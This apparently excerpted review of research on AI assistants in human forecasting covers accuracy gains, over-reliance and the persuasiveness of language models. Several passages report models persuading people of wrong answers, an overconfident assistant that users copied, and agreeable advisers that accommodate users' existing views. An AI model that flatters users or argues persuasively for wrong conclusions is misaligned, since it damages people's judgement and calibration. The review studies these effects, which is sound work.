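Average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. Less skilled forecasters gained no more than skilled ones.

The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, strongly affected these results. Without it, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the comparison without it is weaker evidence than the one that includes it.

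### Why bad advice helped

The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions, so it is surprising that its users did so well. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself may have helped, by getting people to think about the future in numbers. But the control group also had to talk to a chatbot. If reflection were the main cause, we might also expect forecasts to improve fairly evenly across the questions. Instead, about 90% of the overconfident assistant's net benefit came from the hash rate, the Dow Jones index and the number of flights. On the rouble, its users did worse than the control group.

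A better explanation is that the assistant gave people numbers of roughly the right size. Few people know what a hash rate is, and some participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median answer among people with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. A forecast that is 57% too high is very useful to someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of 100,000. Across the questions, most of the overconfident assistant's advantage came from its users giving fewer answers with the largest possible error.

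This doesn't explain why the superforecasting assistant failed to help on the same question, since its own forecast was only 49% too low. Perhaps people were more willing to copy a number that came without caveats. The assistants could also have supplied facts, such as what a hash rate is or its recent level. The experiment can't separate the effect of those facts from that of the forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, also notes that the study does not isolate the cause of the gain.

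Six questions are also very few. The difference from the control group was highly significant, but the significance test treats the questions as fixed, so it tests only whether other people would have given similar answers to the same six. Each assistant's users beat the control group on five of the six questions, but six tosses of a fair coin produce five or more heads 11% of the time. The study also had no group that forecast without a chatbot, so the weak control assistant may have caused part of the difference by distracting or misleading people.

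### Whether the forecasts became too alike

If many people consult the same model, they may all adopt its mistakes, and their combined forecast could get worse even as their individual forecasts improve. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this by comparing medians, which a few extreme answers hardly affect.

| Median-based error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
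|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Without the hash rate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

They concluded that neither assistant consistently harmed the group's forecast. That is fair for the superforecasting assistant, but the bottom row gives reason for concern about the other one. Without the hash rate, that assistant lowered the average error from 0.67 to 0.47 but nearly doubled the median-based error. We would expect this pattern if it kept some people from making absurd guesses but made many of the others' forecasts worse.

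The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are the errors of each group's median forecast or the medians of its members' errors. Only the first would measure the accuracy of the combined forecast. If half of a group is 10 too high and the other half 10 too low, the median error is 10, but their median forecast is exactly right. Neither figure measures how similar the forecasts were.

### The answer and the reasons for it

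Newer experiments have used stronger models than GPT-4-Turbo, which is now three years old. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.5 (released in February 2025) to separate the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its arguments. In the relevant experiment, 420 students answered two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic, then received advice on five of them. Some saw only a message such as "The correct answer is: A", while others could talk to the model for up to five minutes. On the first four questions, the advice was always right for half the students and always wrong for the rest. On the fifth, the advice always contradicted a correct answer that the student had been very confident about (95% on average).

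| Advice on the first four questions | Gave up the correct answer after a bare message | Gave up the correct answer after a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and students learned the answers | 25% | 67% |
| Wrong, and students learned the answers | 6% | 21% |
| Right, without feedback | 19% | 38% |
| Wrong, without feedback | 16% | 48% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after the model's advice, compared with 17% after the bare message. Students took the adviser's record into account only if they had learned the right answer after each question. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Forecasters usually lack such feedback too, because they may wait months to find out whether the advice was good.

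In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues had the model disagree with students about questions the students were unsure of. The students' accuracy didn't really change (51% before, 47% after), but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. The adviser was right only half the time on these questions, so the conversations couldn't be expected to improve accuracy much, but they could still greatly harm calibration.

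Other studies have compared showing people a prediction alone with showing them a prediction and an explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without meaningfully improving accuracy or calibration. People who saw only the prediction were better at following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that richer presentations of a model's advice made people agree with it more often, whether or not it was right.

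*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite in an experiment where people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Followed the model when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
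| Prediction and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With explanations, people did better than the model alone, which is rare in this kind of research. They probably did so because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can spot a faulty step in the argument. Much of a model's rationale for a forecast consists of facts about the world, which a forecaster can't check just by thinking harder. Explanations of forecasts may therefore increase trust without improving judgement, though none of these studies tested that.

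### Advice from more than one model

A forecaster might protect herself by asking several models and looking at where they disagree, but little research has tested this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from several AIs, notes that most experiments have used only one AI, so little is known about the pressure to conform that several might create.

The closest evidence on forecasts is from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), in which people made a forecast, saw advice from one or two sources and then revised their forecast. The sources included a company's AI and a personal AI. With one adviser, people gave their own first forecast an estimated 35% to 45% of the weight in their final forecast and gave the advice the rest. With two advisers, they gave their first forecast about a third. Most of the second adviser's weight therefore seems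 to have come from the first adviser's. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than first forecasts, whether people had one adviser or two.

Giving her own forecast a third of the weight would be right if the person and both models were equally accurate and made independent errors. But different models tend to make the same mistakes. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, and the person's errors were independent of both, she should give her own forecast 47% of the weight. People who treat two similar models as independent will give too little weight to what they know and the models don't.

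A person can also read conflicting rationales from a single model. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for answers to common-sense questions. Reading model-written arguments for an answer, against it or both shifted people's ratings, even though they could have relied on everyday knowledge. The questions didn't involve forecasting uncertain outcomes, so the study can't show whether reading both sides would improve forecasts.

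### When following advice is a mistake

Much of this research treats agreement with a wrong model as a sign of bias. Collins objected to this interpretation of Charvi Rastogi's experiments, in which the researchers had overstated the model's accuracy. A calculation supports him. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, believes that a model is right 85% of the time, and has no reason to think their errors are related. By her estimate, the probability that the model is right and she is wrong is 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, and the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. She should therefore expect the model to be right in 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.09) = 79% of their disagreements, so she should follow it.

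If the model's true accuracy is also 60%, it will be right in only half the cases where she and the model disagree. She then gains nothing by following it, but the mistake is in what the experimenters told her about its accuracy. Unlike the number on the rigged wheel, a forecast from a model with a good record is evidence about the answer.

Collins also points out that in these experiments, everything that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice. He thinks relying too little on good models is the more common problem. He cites a 2018 experiment in which people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate, and a 2024 review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone.

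The figures in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fit this view. The model was right 75% of the time. People rejected its correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and its wrong advice in 9.7%, so their accuracy was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7, or about 64%, lower than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of its advice. Looking only at the wrong advice, which people accepted 61% of the time, might have suggested that they trusted the model too much.

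People may have less to add to forecasts as models improve. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had people and models predict the success of ongoing crowdfunding projects. Teams that combined the two did not beat the best model alone.

To show over-reliance, a study has to record what people thought before they saw the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that researchers otherwise can't distinguish people who relied on the model from people who already agreed with it. The study also has to include right and wrong advice in the proportions that participants had reason to expect. Researchers can then calculate what weight on the advice would have minimized expected error, using only what participants could have known. People over-relied if they gave the advice more weight than that. If the best weight was 0.6 and they used 0.4, then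 no matter how many wrong forecasts they copied, they under-relied on the advice.

By this standard, the students without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues may have been reasonable to trust the model at first. They had little evidence that it was unreliable, and chatbots are usually right about such questions. The students who saw it make four mistakes in a row had less reason to trust it, yet when they were unsure of the fifth answer, 61% still adopted the model's.

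### Why persuasive advisers need to be accurate

Models are now better than skilled people at changing minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including world champions. When arguing for positions on British policy, the models moved listeners' agreement by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8 for the debaters and 5 for ordinary people. In a separate test, a model was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

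The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for debaters. When the researchers restricted a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few groups, the difference between those figures is uncertain. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

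If readers can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of a rationale depends on the model that writes it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers in a quiz in which about a third of the questions were forecasts. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others worked with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly chose whether the persuader, human or model, argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

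People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised this by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders, who also earned money for succeeding, changed it by 7.8 points in each direction. If these effects stayed the same whatever the mix of right and wrong advice, the average effect would depend on the adviser's accuracy as follows:

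| How often the adviser is right | Effect of human persuader | Effect of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.6 points | −4.2 points |
| 50% | 0 | −1.5 points |
| 80% | +4.7 points | +6.7 points |

Claude would have to be right more than 55% of the time to be better than no adviser. Its persuasiveness increases both the benefit of good advice and the damage from bad advice. The calculation combines all question types, so the threshold for forecasts alone may differ. As the quiz went on, Claude's success rate at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question.

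The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found had mostly faded when they contacted people again, usually about ten months later. The models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is less reassuring for forecasting, because people who ask a model for advice will often submit their forecasts right after the conversation.

A model that only gives advice may also have much less influence than one that tries to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But they made the same decisions about a charitable donation whether they had AI advice, human advice or none. The AI advisers tended to accommodate the user's view, so they recommended much the same amounts as the human ones. An agreeable model may therefore make a forecaster more confident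 in her existing opinion without giving her new information.

### Looking for influence on real forecasts

Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had already influenced forecasters on Metaculus. The study used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. For each question, it compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023, and tested whether the community had moved towards forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

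The community's forecast had moved slightly towards the model's, but people and models can both move towards the truth without influencing each other. Once Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, the remaining pull towards the model was 0.023, which was not significant (p = 0.36). If a model's forecast was 50 points above the community's, a pull of that size would move the community by about one point. Plausible values ranged from 1.4 points away from the model to 3.7 points towards it. There was also no sign that the community's forecasts became less varied.

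This is weak evidence that chatbots had no influence. If the true pull was 0.023, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough for an 80% chance, but the study's standard error implies about 1,300. The second forecast also came only about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people can have been consulting it regularly. Nobody could have consulted the models in the study, which came out later. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, which gave them good reason to ignore a chatbot's forecasts. A repeat today would involve better models and many more people who use them.
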